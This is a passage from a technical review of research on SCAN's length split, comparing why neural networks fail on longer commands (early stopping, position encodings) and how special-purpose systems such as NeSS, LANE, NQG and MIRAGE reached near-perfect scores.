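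Length was still a serious obstacle for other networks. Csordás and colleagues' Transformers with ordinary numbered positions scored at most 36% at any cutoff. They scored 0% at several of the highest cutoffs, even though the training set there contains thousands of commands with the construction. The convolutional network that Dessì and Baroni tested also scored near 0% on the standard split, so it failed even on the 776 commands made of familiar clauses.

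Training commands can be shortened without losing a construction. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023) describes an extended version of SCAN in which a command can have any number of "and"s and "after"s within a length limit. To make a training set of shorter commands, the researchers cut long commands at these words and kept as many of the pieces as would fit. The cuts leave clauses whole, so a phrase like "walk around left thrice" can stay in the training set.

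### Should a learner have managed anyway?

Lake and Baroni could reply that none of this excuses the networks' failure. The training set contains "walk around left", "walk around left twice", "walk opposite left thrice" and even "turn around left thrice", which needs only 12 actions. A learner that understands "thrice" as "do the whole phrase three times" can apply it to "walk around left" without an example. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes a system that writes rules instead of actions. One rule it found translates "x thrice" into the actions for x, repeated three times, and this rule covers the missing construction without changes.

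*ALTA* (2024) tests more directly whether the training commands are sufficient. ALTA is a programming language whose programs compile into Transformer weights. Its developers wrote a program that works out the structure of a SCAN command, then produces the actions. They removed every rule, and every condition within a rule, that made no difference to the training commands. The reduced program still got 100% on the length split, so the training set exercises every rule the program needs.

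The check is informative because a program can fail it. The same researchers wrote a program that decides whether a string has an odd or even number of ones by counting them. After the same reduction, it had no rules for counts larger than those in training, so it failed on strings with more ones. But the SCAN program had an advantage over a network, because its developers already knew how to break commands into parts. A program with a separate rule for every combination of "around" and "thrice" would have lost the rule for the missing construction. Whether the training set is sufficient therefore depends partly on the knowledge built into the learner.

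In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) discuss a stricter standard of fairness that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019. This standard requires the training set to show each operation applied to every form of input it takes in the test. The test can therefore use new words in familiar kinds of phrase, but not new kinds of phrase. By this standard the length split looks unfair, because "thrice" never follows a phrase like "walk around left" in training.

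Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict. They note that Geiger and colleagues call their condition sufficient for fairness in one place and a minimal requirement in another. Writing about a different dataset, they argue that leaving a combination out of the training data makes a test harder but not unreasonable. The same argument applies to SCAN. They attribute failures on such tests largely to training data with too few kinds of phrase. SCAN has only seven kinds, counting phrases with "turn" separately, and "thrice" follows six of them in the standard training set.

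The reply is right that the networks failed at something the training data made possible. But most of the test set also requires combining "around" with "thrice", and networks have trouble with such combinations even when the answers are no longer than those in training. Auersperger and Pecina (2021), in *Solving SCAN Tasks with Data Augmentation and Input Embeddings*, removed every command containing "around left twice" or "around right twice" from training and tested networks on those commands. The test answers have at most 40 actions, while the training answers go up to 48. The training set still contains "around" with "thrice", and "twice" with other phrases.

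An ordinary recurrent network with attention got 10.05% of the test commands right. Auersperger and Pecina's modified network got 8.78%, which fell to 5.53% when they added training commands with 100 made-up directions. Their method had scored about 99% on the "jump" test and nearly 100% on "around right". They suggest that a network can pass those tests by matching a word such as "jump" or "right" to its own action. Neither "around" nor "twice" has its own action, so the network has to combine two patterns of repetition. "Around … thrice" requires the same kind of combination, and in the length split it also requires a longer answer.

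## Why did networks stop too early, and did fixing that solve the problem?

To get a SCAN command right, a network has to write the correct actions and stop in the right place. Exact-match scoring does not separate these two skills. Many networks stopped too early on the length split, and researchers found a way to largely fix this in Transformers. But even with the fix, Transformers still failed about 80% of the standard test.

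Lake and Baroni were the first to separate the two skills on SCAN, by telling the network how long the correct answer was. Whenever the network produced the end-of-sequence token too soon, they ignored it and took the most probable action instead. They reasoned that this would fix nearly all the errors if early stopping was the whole problem, and few of them if the problem was more fundamental. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for a small GRU, their best network on this split, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the LSTM that was best overall.

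Even with this help, the GRU's accuracy fell from 95.76% on 24-action commands to 22.8% on 48-action commands. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the missing construction ("walk around left thrice" and its variants) is rare in 24-action commands but appears in every 48-action command.

On some tasks, early stopping is the whole problem. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) describes a network that had to apply a chain of lookup tables in order. On chains longer than those in training, everything it output was correct, but it often stopped too soon. The accuracy of a Transformer-style attention network on the same task dropped from 100% to 0% when the input grew by only three tokens.

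### Training without an end-of-sequence token

Newman and colleagues suspected that learning when to stop also makes a network worse at writing the actions. To give the end token a high probability at the right moment, a network has to keep track of how far through the answer it is. LSTMs are good at this kind of counting, but a count learned from short answers may be misleading on longer ones.

They therefore trained each network in two ways, with the end token after every training answer and without it. A network trained without the token never stops by itself, so they could test it only by stopping its output at the correct length, called the oracle length. To make the comparison fair, they also used the oracle length for the networks trained with the token, setting that token's probability to zero until the answer was long enough. They did this for an LSTM and a Transformer at eleven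 length cutoffs from 22 to 40. The table gives the median percentage of test commands correct over five runs at six of these cutoffs.

| Network | End token in training | Told the length | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | no | 16 | 8 | 61 | 64 | 67 | 85 |
| LSTM | yes | yes | 18 | 46 | 71 | 77 | 84 | 95 |
| LSTM | no | yes | 61 | 57 | 83 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
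| Transformer | yes | no | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Transformer | yes | yes | 53 | 51 | 76 | 57 | 66 | 97 |
| Transformer | no | yes | 58 | 54 | 82 | 85 | 82 | 100 |

At the standard cutoff of 22, the LSTM and the Transformer failed for different reasons. Giving the LSTM the correct output length raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, but also leaving the end token out of its training raised it by another 43. So the LSTM trained with the token usually produced wrong actions even when it could not stop early. Giving the Transformer the length raised its accuracy from 0% to 53%, and leaving out the token added only 5 points.

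The Transformer's result at a cutoff of 40 is the clearest case of a pure stopping failure. At this cutoff, the test set has only 128 commands, all of which need 48 actions. The Transformer got none of them right without being given the length of the answer, and 97% right with it. In the training data, a 41st token is always the end token, so a network can learn to stop at position 41 at the latest. That rule fits every training example but makes every test answer too short.

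The 61% and 58% at the standard cutoff probably overstate how well the networks could write the actions, because a network given the correct length can complete a final "thrice" just by repeating actions. Newman and colleagues also point out that a network trained without the end token cannot be used by itself, because in practice nobody knows the right length in advance.

### What happened inside the networks

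Newman and colleagues first looked inside LSTMs trained on a simpler task, predicting strings of balanced brackets. The strings had two kinds of bracket, nested up to 4, 6 or 8 deep, and the test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings. The score measured how often a network gave the correct closing bracket a clearly higher probability than the wrong one. The LSTMs trained with an end token scored 60%, 68% and 68% at the three depths, and those trained without it scored 86%, 98% and 96%.

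They then plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation. The states clustered by which brackets were still open. In the LSTMs trained with the end token, these clusters were stretched into what Newman and colleagues call "length manifolds", and the state moved across each one as the string went on. On longer strings, the states bunched up at the tips of the clusters or left them, and the network started closing brackets wrongly.

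On SCAN they saw a different pattern. Once the end token became the most probable next token for the LSTM trained with it, that LSTM's hidden state stayed in a single cluster, which they call a "length attractor". When they forced the LSTM to continue, it tended to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones. For "walk around left twice and walk around left thrice", its output ended in a repeating WALK WALK JUMP, although the command doesn't include "jump". The LSTM trained without the token had no such cluster, and its hidden states kept moving.

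These plots are weaker evidence than the scores. The two plotted directions capture less than a third of the variation in the SCAN states, and both LSTMs still tracked position, as the task requires. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more convincing, because the end token was the only difference. Lake and Baroni's small GRU did about as well with the oracle length as Newman and colleagues' LSTM trained without the token. Newman and colleagues guess that the GRU may never have learned a length attractor, because GRUs count less well than LSTMs.

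The researchers had no ready way to keep the benefit of leaving out the end-of-sequence token and still have a network that could stop. For the bracket strings, a simple classifier that read the hidden state predicted where a string was allowed to end, with at least 92% accuracy on the long strings. They found nothing as simple for SCAN. They suggested that a network might instead keep something like a checklist of which parts of the command it has carried out, so that stopping would depend on the command and not on the number of actions written.

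### Translation from German to English

The gain from leaving out the end token did not carry over reliably to real language. Newman and colleagues took 500,000 German-English sentence pairs, trained translation models on pairs whose English sentence had at most 10, 15 or 25 tokens, and tested them on longer ones. They removed the final punctuation because it would have marked the end of a sentence almost as clearly as the token does. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. The oracle here ended each translation at the point within 7 tokens of the reference length that gave the highest BLEU score.

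On the longer sentences, the oracle raised the scores of networks trained with the end token by 2.9 to 5.2 points, so the decision about when to stop affected the results. Leaving the token out of training changed the scores by between -0.2 and +1.3 points. Newman and colleagues suspect that ordinary sentences contain many subtler signs of how close the end is, and that a network can pick these up with or without the token. Even with the oracle, networks trained on sentences of up to 10 tokens scored only about 5 on longer ones, compared with about 26 on new sentences of familiar length.

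### Absolute and relative positions

An LSTM reads tokens one at a time, so it doesn't need to be told their order. A Transformer processes them in parallel, so most Transformers are given explicit information about position. This is usually an absolute encoding, which assigns a list of numbers to each position (first, second, third and so on) and adds it to the list for the word there. Some networks, such as Dessì and Baroni's convolutional network, learn these lists and so have none for positions beyond those seen in training. Others compute them from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, which give a value for any position. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, suggested that the waves might help with longer sequences, but Newman and colleagues' Transformer used them and still failed.

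A relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens instead. When a Transformer writes token t, it computes a score for each available token i, which determines how much attention that token gets. Without position information, the score is q<sub>t</sub> · k<sub>i</sub>, the product of two lists of numbers computed from the two tokens. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, describe how the language model T5 adds a learned number b that depends only on the distance:

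score(t, i) = q<sub>t</sub> · k<sub>i</sub> + b(t − i).

Being three tokens back then has the same effect at position 45 as at position 5. T5 also uses a single value of b for all distances beyond a threshold, so even distances that never occurred in training have a usable value.

Csordás and colleagues argued that absolute positions were the main cause of the stopping problem in Transformers. They tested this on the same eleven cutoffs with another relative encoding, taken from an earlier language model, Transformer-XL. They trained their networks with the end token, and the networks had to stop by themselves. They also tried sharing one set of weights across all layers, which lets every layer use an operation learned in any one of them. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer has its own weights and has to learn the operation separately.

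The table shows the percentage of test commands answered correctly, again as the median of five runs. The first row gives the number of training commands that contain the missing construction, which is calculated from the grammar.

| | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training commands with the construction | 0 | 8 | 200 | 712 | 1,160 | 3,016 |
| Absolute positions | 0 | 4 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 0 |
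| Absolute positions, shared layers | 2 | 5 | 14 | 21 | 26 | 0 |
| Relative positions | 20 | 12 | 31 | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| Relative positions, shared layers | 20 | 12 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The results at a cutoff of 40 support Csordás and colleagues' explanation. Switching from absolute to relative position encoding raised the score from 0% to 100% on commands that need 48 actions, with no oracle. The networks were otherwise the same, so the position encoding must be responsible for the improvement. But it can't be the cause of early stopping in general, because LSTMs also stop too early and have no position encoding.

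At low cutoffs, the scores depended on the number of examples of the construction, and eight were not enough. With 200 examples, the network with shared layers reached 71% and the one without reached 31%. With 1,160, both reached 100%. Shared layers therefore seem to reduce the number of examples a network needs to use the construction in longer commands. They did not help the networks with absolute positions.

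Csordás and colleagues write that their networks with relative positions outperform Newman and colleagues' Transformers that were trained without the end token and given the correct output length. This is true of their network with shared layers at cutoffs of 25 and above. At cutoffs of 22 and 24, it scored 20% and 12%, while the older Transformers scored 58% and 54%. The older Transformers probably did better there because the output length helps with the construction itself, while relative positions only help with familiar parts in longer answers.

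### Why relative positions help, and where they might not

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised form of training leads to correct answers on longer inputs for some tasks. These are tasks that a Transformer can do with two limited kinds of position information: signals that repeat at regular intervals, and attention that depends on distance over a fixed range. The proof also requires the Transformer to use position in the same way wherever in the sequence the task begins. Relative encodings have this property by design. A network with absolute encodings has to learn it, and training on SCAN does little to encourage this, because every training answer starts at position 1.

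The theorem holds only once the training inputs are long enough, and it doesn't specify how long, so we can't use it to determine whether 22 actions should suffice. But it suggests one reason why "around … thrice" is hard. Huang and colleagues note that Transformers trained to copy short strings often fail on longer ones that contain repeated substrings, and SCAN answers contain many repeats. The answer to "walk around left thrice" is LTURN WALK repeated twelve times. The most recent actions are the same after the eighth pair as after the twelfth, so they aren't enough to determine whether the network should continue. It has to keep some kind of count, and no single clause in the standard training set needs more than eight such pairs.

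### Later position encodings tested on SCAN

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five options on ten tasks, including SCAN. They trained Transformers of about 107 million parameters from scratch for each task. T5's relative encoding did best among the explicit encodings. ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to distance, came in the middle. Absolute positions and rotary encoding did poorly. Rotary encoding, which is common in large language models, rotates the lists of numbers by an angle that depends on position. It is relative in principle, since the scores depend only on distance, but on longer sequences it behaved more like an absolute encoding.

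Using no position encoding did as well as T5's encoding or better. This is possible because each token in these networks can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the token at position t attends equally to all t of these tokens, and the start marker contributes a 1 while the others contribute 0, the result is 1/t, from which later parts of the network can work out the position. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that such a network can represent both absolute and relative positions. On SCAN commands, the attention patterns of their trained network without position encoding were closest to those of the network with T5's relative encoding. Their overall ranking averages over all ten tasks, so it does not mean that leaving out position encoding solves SCAN.

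Another approach is to keep every position number within the range used in training. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw random numbers between 0 and 1 during training, sort them, and use them as the positions of the tokens. For testing, they space the positions evenly over the same range, so the positions in a longer sequence are closer together. They report that this method worked at least as well as no position encoding across their tasks when combined with sine-wave or rotary positions, but did worse than no encoding on SCAN when combined with ALiBi.

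Shimizu and colleagues used a cutoff of 25 actions instead of the standard 22, so their training commands included the construction. This also means their SCAN results can't be compared with scores on the standard split. Even so, the errors they print include a command with the construction, "look around right thrice and turn opposite right", which both their rotary network and the ordinary one got wrong. It needs 26 actions, one more than the longest training answer.

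Changing the attention mechanism in other ways has helped less. In a standard Transformer, each attention head learns one rule for where to look and one for what to retrieve, and always uses the two together. *Compositional Attention* (Mittal, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) lets the network recombine these rules freely, and tests this on SCAN in a Transformer with shared layers. At a cutoff of 22, no version averaged more than 2%. The best result at any cutoff was 49%, at 27, where Csordás and colleagues' relative networks reached 100%. The scores are also noisy. The paper lists cutoffs of 28 and 29 separately, but they give the same split because no SCAN command needs exactly 29 actions. One version scored 4% at 28 and 11% at 29.

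*Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on the standard length split without an oracle, even for the longest test answers. Its position encoding, PRISM, gives each token a probability distribution over positions instead of a single number. At each step, the network can shift this distribution forwards or backwards, leave it unchanged, or reset it to position zero. It could therefore restart the count at the beginning of each phrase and stay within the range of positions it was trained on.

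But Lee also changed the task. The network first learns to write out the repetitions, so that "walk around left thrice" becomes "walk around left" three times, and only then writes the actions. The training data contain these intermediate steps for every command. This removes most of the difficulty of the missing construction, because a network that has learned to write out "thrice" for other phrases can do the same here, and it already knows the actions for "walk around left". The reported scores are also averages of the three best accuracies reached during training, which favours chance peaks. Lee's result is good evidence that a network can produce long answers when it has learned the right intermediate steps, but it is not comparable to the 20% accuracy of networks that had to find those steps themselves.

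### How much of the failure was stopping?

For Transformers, stopping too early was almost the entire problem at a cutoff of 40, but not at the standard cutoff of 22. At 40, telling the network the output length raised its score from 0% to 97%, and relative position encoding solved the problem without that help. At 22, changing the position encoding raised the score by about 20 points. The remaining 80 points match the share of test commands that contain the missing construction.

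LSTMs are harder to judge because they have no position encoding to replace. At a cutoff of 22, preventing early stopping raised accuracy by 2 points for Newman and colleagues' LSTM and by about 10 for Lake and Baroni's. Leaving the end token out of training raised it much more, but the oracle length makes it hard to tell how much of that gain came from writing the actions better. Even with that gain, 39% of the test commands were wrong.

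Csordás and colleagues also think the problem of longer sequences is not fully solved. They think progress at the low cutoffs requires networks that treat different rules as analogous, so that the networks can combine known parts in a new way without being trained on an example of that combination.

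## How did special-purpose systems reach 100%, and what were they given?

In 2020, while ordinary networks still scored about 20%, several special-purpose systems reached 100% on the standard length split. All of them break a command into pieces, translate the pieces and combine the results, so none has to write a 48-action answer from start to finish. The systems differ in which parts of this procedure were built in and which were learned.

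### Writing rules instead of actions

*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* uses a neural network that reads about 100 example commands with their answers and writes a grammar, a list of rewrite rules that might explain them. An ordinary program then applies the grammar to the same examples. If any answer is wrong, the network writes another grammar. The search stops at the first grammar that gets every example right, and that grammar, rather than the network, translates the test commands.

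The grammar it found for SCAN has 14 rules, listed here in an order that gives the right answers:

```
x and y       ->  [x] [y]
x after y     ->  [y] [x]
x twice       ->  [x] [x]
x thrice      ->  [x] [x] [x]
u opposite v  ->  [v] [v] [u]
u around v    ->  [v] [u], four times over
u v           ->  [v] [u]
walk -> WALK    look -> LOOK     run -> RUN    jump -> JUMP
left -> LTURN   right -> RTURN   turn -> (nothing)
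```

Here x and y each stand for any string of words, and u and v each stand for exactly one word. Square brackets again mean "the actions for", which the program works out by applying the same list of rules. It goes down the list and uses the first rule that matches. Because "turn" translates into no actions, the grammar doesn't need separate rules for phrases like "turn around left".

The researchers trained the network for 48 hours on about nine million random grammars instead of on SCAN. Each grammar had 4 to 9 rules for single words and 3 to 7 rules for combining phrases, and the network had to recover these rules from 30 to 50 examples. The researchers also adjusted this family of grammars so that it would include SCAN's grammar. They let words translate into nothing, as "turn" does, and allowed a final rule that swaps two neighbouring words, as "walk left" requires.

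On the length split, the search took 39 seconds on average. It tried about 1,500 grammars and used about 150 of the 16,990 training commands. The method needed both the network and the checking. When the researchers took the network's single most probable grammar without checking it, the score was 0%. The score was also 0% when they kept the checking but replaced the network with a program that listed about 1,000 grammars a second for three minutes. Finding the right grammar is therefore difficult, even though this family is known to contain it.

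### Why the right grammar works at any length

For example, the command "jump around left thrice" never appears in the training set. The rule for "thrice" applies first and produces three copies of "jump around left". The rule for "around" then turns each copy into 8 actions, for a total of 24. No rule refers to the length of the answer, and no step depends on how many actions come before it.

The general argument is an induction on the number of words. The single-word rules translate the shortest pieces, and every combining rule breaks a command into shorter pieces. If the grammar translates those pieces correctly and the rule puts them together correctly, the translation of the whole command is correct. The same 14 rules would also turn "jump around left thrice thrice" into 72 actions, although SCAN has no such command.

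However, a grammar can fit the training commands and still be wrong. Suppose we change the rule for "around" so that its second slot accepts any phrase, and place it after the rule for "twice" but before the rule for "thrice". The changed grammar parses "jump around left thrice" as "jump around (left thrice)" and produces LTURN LTURN LTURN JUMP four times, which is 16 actions instead of 24.

No training command reveals this mistake. The only training commands that apply "thrice" to an "around" phrase use "turn", as in "turn around left thrice", and both readings of that phrase give twelve left turns. The changed grammar therefore gets all 16,990 training commands right. On the test, it gets 19.8% right, exactly the 776 commands without the missing construction.

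Several ordinary networks also scored 19.8%. A complete and consistent set of rules can get this score by applying two of them in the wrong order, though this doesn't show that the networks had learned such a grammar. It does show that the training commands alone don't determine the answers to four fifths of the test. A learner also needs some preference, such as for treating "thrice" like "twice". The grammar that the search found gets the order right because its slots for "around" accept only single words, and "left thrice" is two words.

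### A stack machine with a neural controller

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, ran into this very mistake. In their system, NeSS, a neural network writes instructions for a small machine instead of writing actions. The machine has a memory and a stack, which is a pile of unfinished pieces that it works on from the top. It has seven instructions:

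| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| SHIFT | moves the next word of the command onto the top level of the stack |
| REDUCE | replaces the content of the top level with actions |
| PUSH | opens a new level |
| POP | closes the top level and adds its content to the level below |
| CONCAT_M | joins chosen pieces, in any order and with repeats, and puts the result in memory |
| CONCAT_S | does the same but puts the result on the stack |
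| FINAL | stops and returns the top of the stack as the answer |

For example, while the machine works on "jump around right", the top of the stack holds JUMP and the word "around", and the memory holds RTURN. CONCAT_M joins the two actions into RTURN JUMP. The word "around" stays on the stack, so the network still has the information that this pair must occur four times.

At each step, the network's input is the next word, the top two levels of the stack and the memory. This leaves out most of a long command, so the inputs from long commands look much like those from short ones.

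SCAN does not include the instructions that lead to each answer, so NeSS has to search for them. Chen and colleagues divided the training commands into six lessons, starting with the shortest. For each command, the system tries sequences of up to 256 instructions until one gives the right answer, and the network then learns to produce that sequence. The search could go wrong in two ways. The system could read the whole command and use REDUCE once to write the complete answer, as an ordinary network does, so the designers limited REDUCE to two actions during the search. The system could also reach a right answer by wrong steps. In "walk after jump", it could translate "walk" as JUMP and "jump" as WALK, and then join them in the wrong order. The designers therefore made the search reuse what it had learned in earlier lessons wherever possible.

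Finally, if two commands lead to the same instructions in the same order, the system puts the words at matching positions into one category. "Jump twice" and "jump thrice" differ only in how many copies CONCAT makes, so "twice" and "thrice" go into the same category. The network then tends to choose the same instructions for both, including the same order relative to "around".

With these categories, NeSS scored 100% in all five runs. Without them, it scored 100% in two runs and about 20% in the other three. Chen and colleagues examined the errors and traced the failures mainly to the network handling "right thrice" before "around" in commands like "jump around right thrice". For the other systems that scored about 20%, the only evidence for an explanation is the total score.

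Simpler additions did not solve the length split. An LSTM with a stack built from ordinary network operations scored 17.0% on it. A network designed to treat the four verbs alike scored 99.1% on the "jump" split but 15.9% on length. It makes sense that treating the verbs alike does not help with length, since the difficulty there is in the words that combine phrases.

### Variables in place of finished phrases

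Liu, An and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions*, built a system called LANE that replaces each phrase with a variable after translating it. One neural network, the Composer, picks out a piece of the command that is ready for translation, and a second, the Solver, translates it. A memory stores the actions that each variable stands for.

Suppose LANE is given the command "run opposite left after walk twice" and has already replaced "run opposite left" with a variable x, which stands for LTURN LTURN RUN, and "walk" with a variable y, which stands for WALK. The command is now "x after y twice".

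1. The Composer merges neighbouring items until it has a piece that is ready for translation, here "y twice".
2. The Solver translates this piece into the pattern "y y" and fills in the stored actions, which gives WALK WALK.
3. LANE stores WALK WALK under y, and the command shrinks to "x after y".
4. The Solver translates this into "y x", so the answer is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN RUN.

The Solver's task stays small even when the answer is long. Its input is "x thrice" whether x stands for one action or eight, so a Solver that has learned "walk thrice" in this form doesn't have to learn anything new for "walk around left thrice". The Composer still has to merge the words in the right order.

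Only the final answers are available for training, so LANE learns by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical reward for the result. If the output has a actions, the correct answer has b, and their longest shared stretch has s, the reward is

s / (a + b − s) + 0.5 × (share of steps whose translation contains only variables).

The first part gives credit for partly correct answers. The second encourages LANE to learn the general pattern "x twice" instead of learning "walk twice" and "jump twice" separately.

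LANE scored 100% on the length split, averaged over five runs. It also scored 100% on three MCD splits, which make the combinations of rules in the test as different as possible from those in training. No ordinary network in the comparison scored above 6.5% on these. Liu and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version of LANE | Length | "Around right" | MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|
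| complete | 100% | 100% | 100% on all three |
| without lessons ordered from short to long | 0% | 0% | 0% on all three |
| without the Composer's check for pieces that are ready | 11.1% | 0% | 0.7% to 5.3% |
| without the reward for using variables | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% and 78.8% |

Without the lessons, LANE showed no sign of learning even after several days. Liu and colleagues explain that it has to learn the short commands first because an untrained system almost never gets a reward on a long command, where there are so many ways to merge the words and so many possible outputs.

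"Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions" describes LANE as the first neural model to pass all these tests without "extra resources", meaning extra data or rules specific to the dataset. It counts the program-synthesis system's family of grammars as an extra resource. The distinction is reasonable, because nothing in LANE mentions "twice" or "around". But the definition leaves out the design of the system. LANE's designers supplied the variables, the memory and the reward for using variables, which amount to a strong hint that the task consists of general rules with slots.

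### Looking for the smallest grammar

Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, took a more traditional route. Their parser, NQG, starts with one rule for every training command, so the first grammar is simply the training set. It then looks for a more general rule that makes some of the existing ones unnecessary. For example, a rule that translates "x thrice" into three copies of x makes it unnecessary to store "walk thrice" and "look left thrice" separately. NQG keeps adding rules as long as this reduces the total

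size of the grammar − Σ log<sub>2</sub> (correct derivations / all derivations).

A derivation is a way of applying the rules to a command, and the sum covers all training commands. The first term favours short grammars, and the second penalises grammars that allow many wrong answers besides the right one. When the finished grammar allows several derivations for a new command, a neural network built on the pretrained language model BERT picks one.

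NQG scored 100% on the length split and on the MCD splits. Its designers chose the form of its rules but did not give it a family of SCAN-like grammars or any lessons. Each rule has at most two slots on the command side and can repeat a slot on the action side, as translating "twice" and "thrice" requires. The format slightly extends one that researchers had long used for machine translation, so it was not invented for SCAN. But on questions written by people, the grammar often produced no answer.

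Shaw and colleagues also list a parser by Herzig and Berant that reached 100% on the length split, but its training data included extra information about the structure of the commands.

### Practice without rules

By contrast, Lake's 2019 network got extensive practice but no rules, stack or variables. It was almost perfect on "jump" but scored only 16.64% on length, and the practice material explains much of the gap between the two scores.

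For the "jump" split, Lake made practice problems by reassigning the four actions to the four verbs, using every one of the 24 possible assignments except the real one. These problems drew on the full set of SCAN commands, including the test commands, but never with all four verbs assigned their correct meanings at once. The network could therefore practise the structure of every test command, and only the meanings of the verbs were new in the final test. Similar practice is impossible for the length split because the split holds back long answers and the missing construction.

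For a more direct comparison, the program-synthesis researchers trained Lake's kind of network on their own broad family of grammars. It got the same practice as their system but had to write actions instead of rules. It scored 0.04% on the length split and 0.51% on "jump". Training on many SCAN-like grammars was not enough without the explicit rules and the checking.

Four years later, Lake and Baroni, who designed SCAN, returned to this approach in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard Transformer on a stream of small problems in which words kept changing their meanings. It got at least 99.78% right on "jump" and on two splits that hold out combinations of familiar words, but 0% right on the length split. Lake's older network may have done better there because it had practised giving answers longer than its examples,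 whereas the new training only changed what words meant.

Lake and Baroni conclude that this kind of training helps when a new problem, taken as a whole, resembles the practice problems, but not when it falls outside their range. They don't think length is out of reach in principle. On their own task with nonsense words and coloured circles, a similar Transformer got 77.8% of the longer instructions right, compared with 72.5% for people. They suggest that the right practice problems might also work for SCAN's length split, but leave this to future work. Lake had suggested in 2019 that adding symbolic machinery to the network might allow it to handle longer outputs.

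### MIRAGE: applying one rule at a time

Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, combined explicit rules with practice on random grammars. Their system, MIRAGE, contains a small Transformer with 1.19 million parameters. The Transformer's input is a list of rules, each with a priority, followed by a command. It only marks the operations that have to come first, such as "turn left" in "turn left twice", and does not translate the command.

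A separate program replaces each marked operation with a single placeholder, records what the placeholder stands for, and feeds the shorter command back to the Transformer. When no operations are left, the program expands the placeholders to produce the answer. Noviello and colleagues trained the Transformer only on commands with at most two levels of operations. It generalised worse when they trained it on deeper commands or had it do all the steps at once.

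| System | Length split | All of SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 99.35% | 99.59% |
| Transformer trained on SCAN | 13.58% | – |
| the same, with the list of rules added to its input | 15.86% | – |
| MIRAGE without priorities | – | 71.92% |
| MIRAGE with errors in the rules | – | 0.065% |

The second and third rows show that an ordinary Transformer trained on short SCAN commands still failed on long ones in 2025, and that access to the rules hardly helped a network that had not learned to apply them.

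But the 99.35% and the 13.58% measure different things. MIRAGE's Transformer was never trained on SCAN commands, short or long, so for it the length split is not a shift from short to long. Its scores on the four splits that Noviello and colleagues tested all lie between 99.35% and 99.65%, as we would expect if the splits made no difference. MIRAGE's accuracy also depends completely on the list of rules. It fell to almost nothing with the errors in the last row, which changed the number of neighbouring phrases a rule applies to by only one or two.

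The priorities also matter, because they include the one fact that the standard training set does not determine, which is whether "around" comes before "thrice". One of MIRAGE's two interchangeable methods for extracting rules from examples learns the priorities from demonstrations that carry out a command one step at a time. SCAN itself provides only the final actions.

### Is built-in structure a fair way to pass?

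The systems that scored 99% or more on the length split divide the work between designer and learner in different places:

| System | What the designers supplied | What the system had to find |
|---|---|---|
| program synthesis | a family of grammars that includes SCAN's, and a program to check each attempt | the grammar in the family that fits the examples |
| NeSS | a stack machine, lessons, a limit on REDUCE and a method for grouping words | the instructions for each command, and which words belong together |
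| LANE | variables, a memory, lessons and a reward for using variables | where to divide a command, and how to translate each piece |
| NQG | a rule format, a preference for small grammars and a pretrained language model | the rules, and how to choose between derivations |
| MIRAGE | a procedure for applying one rule at a time, and practice on random grammars | the rules and their priorities |

One can read these results as a legitimate scientific answer to Lake and Baroni, who asked what networks lacked and suggested in 2018 that more built-in structure might help. These systems show that certain built-in structure is sufficient, and the experiments that remove one part at a time show which parts matter. No system could have passed without some assumptions, because the training commands fit both the right grammar and one that scores 19.8%.

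Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin (2026) defend a version of this view in *Neuro-symbolic NLP*, a survey of systems that combine networks with symbolic rules. They argue that explicit structure gives a decisive advantage on tasks like SCAN because the system learns rules of combination instead of memorising combinations. Changing the training data can also raise scores to nearly 100%, but they think this sidesteps the weakness in the network's design. They claim the advantage only for tasks with an explicit compositional structure, such as commands and database queries, and report much smaller gains elsewhere.

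The opposite reading is that the designers built in what the network was supposed to learn. SCAN was meant to test whether a network would discover, from examples, that "twice" applies to any phrase, but these systems come with a rule that has a slot for any phrase. Once a system has such a rule for "thrice" and applies it in the right order, it can produce long answers without any further ability, so a perfect score on the length split is not separate evidence that it can handle length. These results would not have surprised Fodor and Pylyshyn, since several of the designs come close to their idea of a network as hardware for a symbol-using system.

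Both readings are partly right, and which one matters more depends on how closely the built-in structure fits SCAN. The claim that the designers supplied the answer is strongest for the program-synthesis system, whose designers adjusted the family of grammars until it included SCAN's, and for MIRAGE, whose Transformer receives a complete list of rules. The claim is weaker for LANE and NQG, whose designers assumed that general rules with slots exist, but which had to learn what each word does from the training commands. None of the five systems is evidence that an ordinary network can discover such rules by itself.

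The number of training examples a system needs is a rough guide to how much its designers built in. Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin report that another system, the Compositional Program Generator, scored 100% on every SCAN split after training on 14 examples, which is also the number of rules in the grammar at the start of this section. With about one example per rule, a system can learn what each word means but has almost no evidence about what form the rules should take, so the designers must have supplied that form.

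## How did language models do, with and without help?

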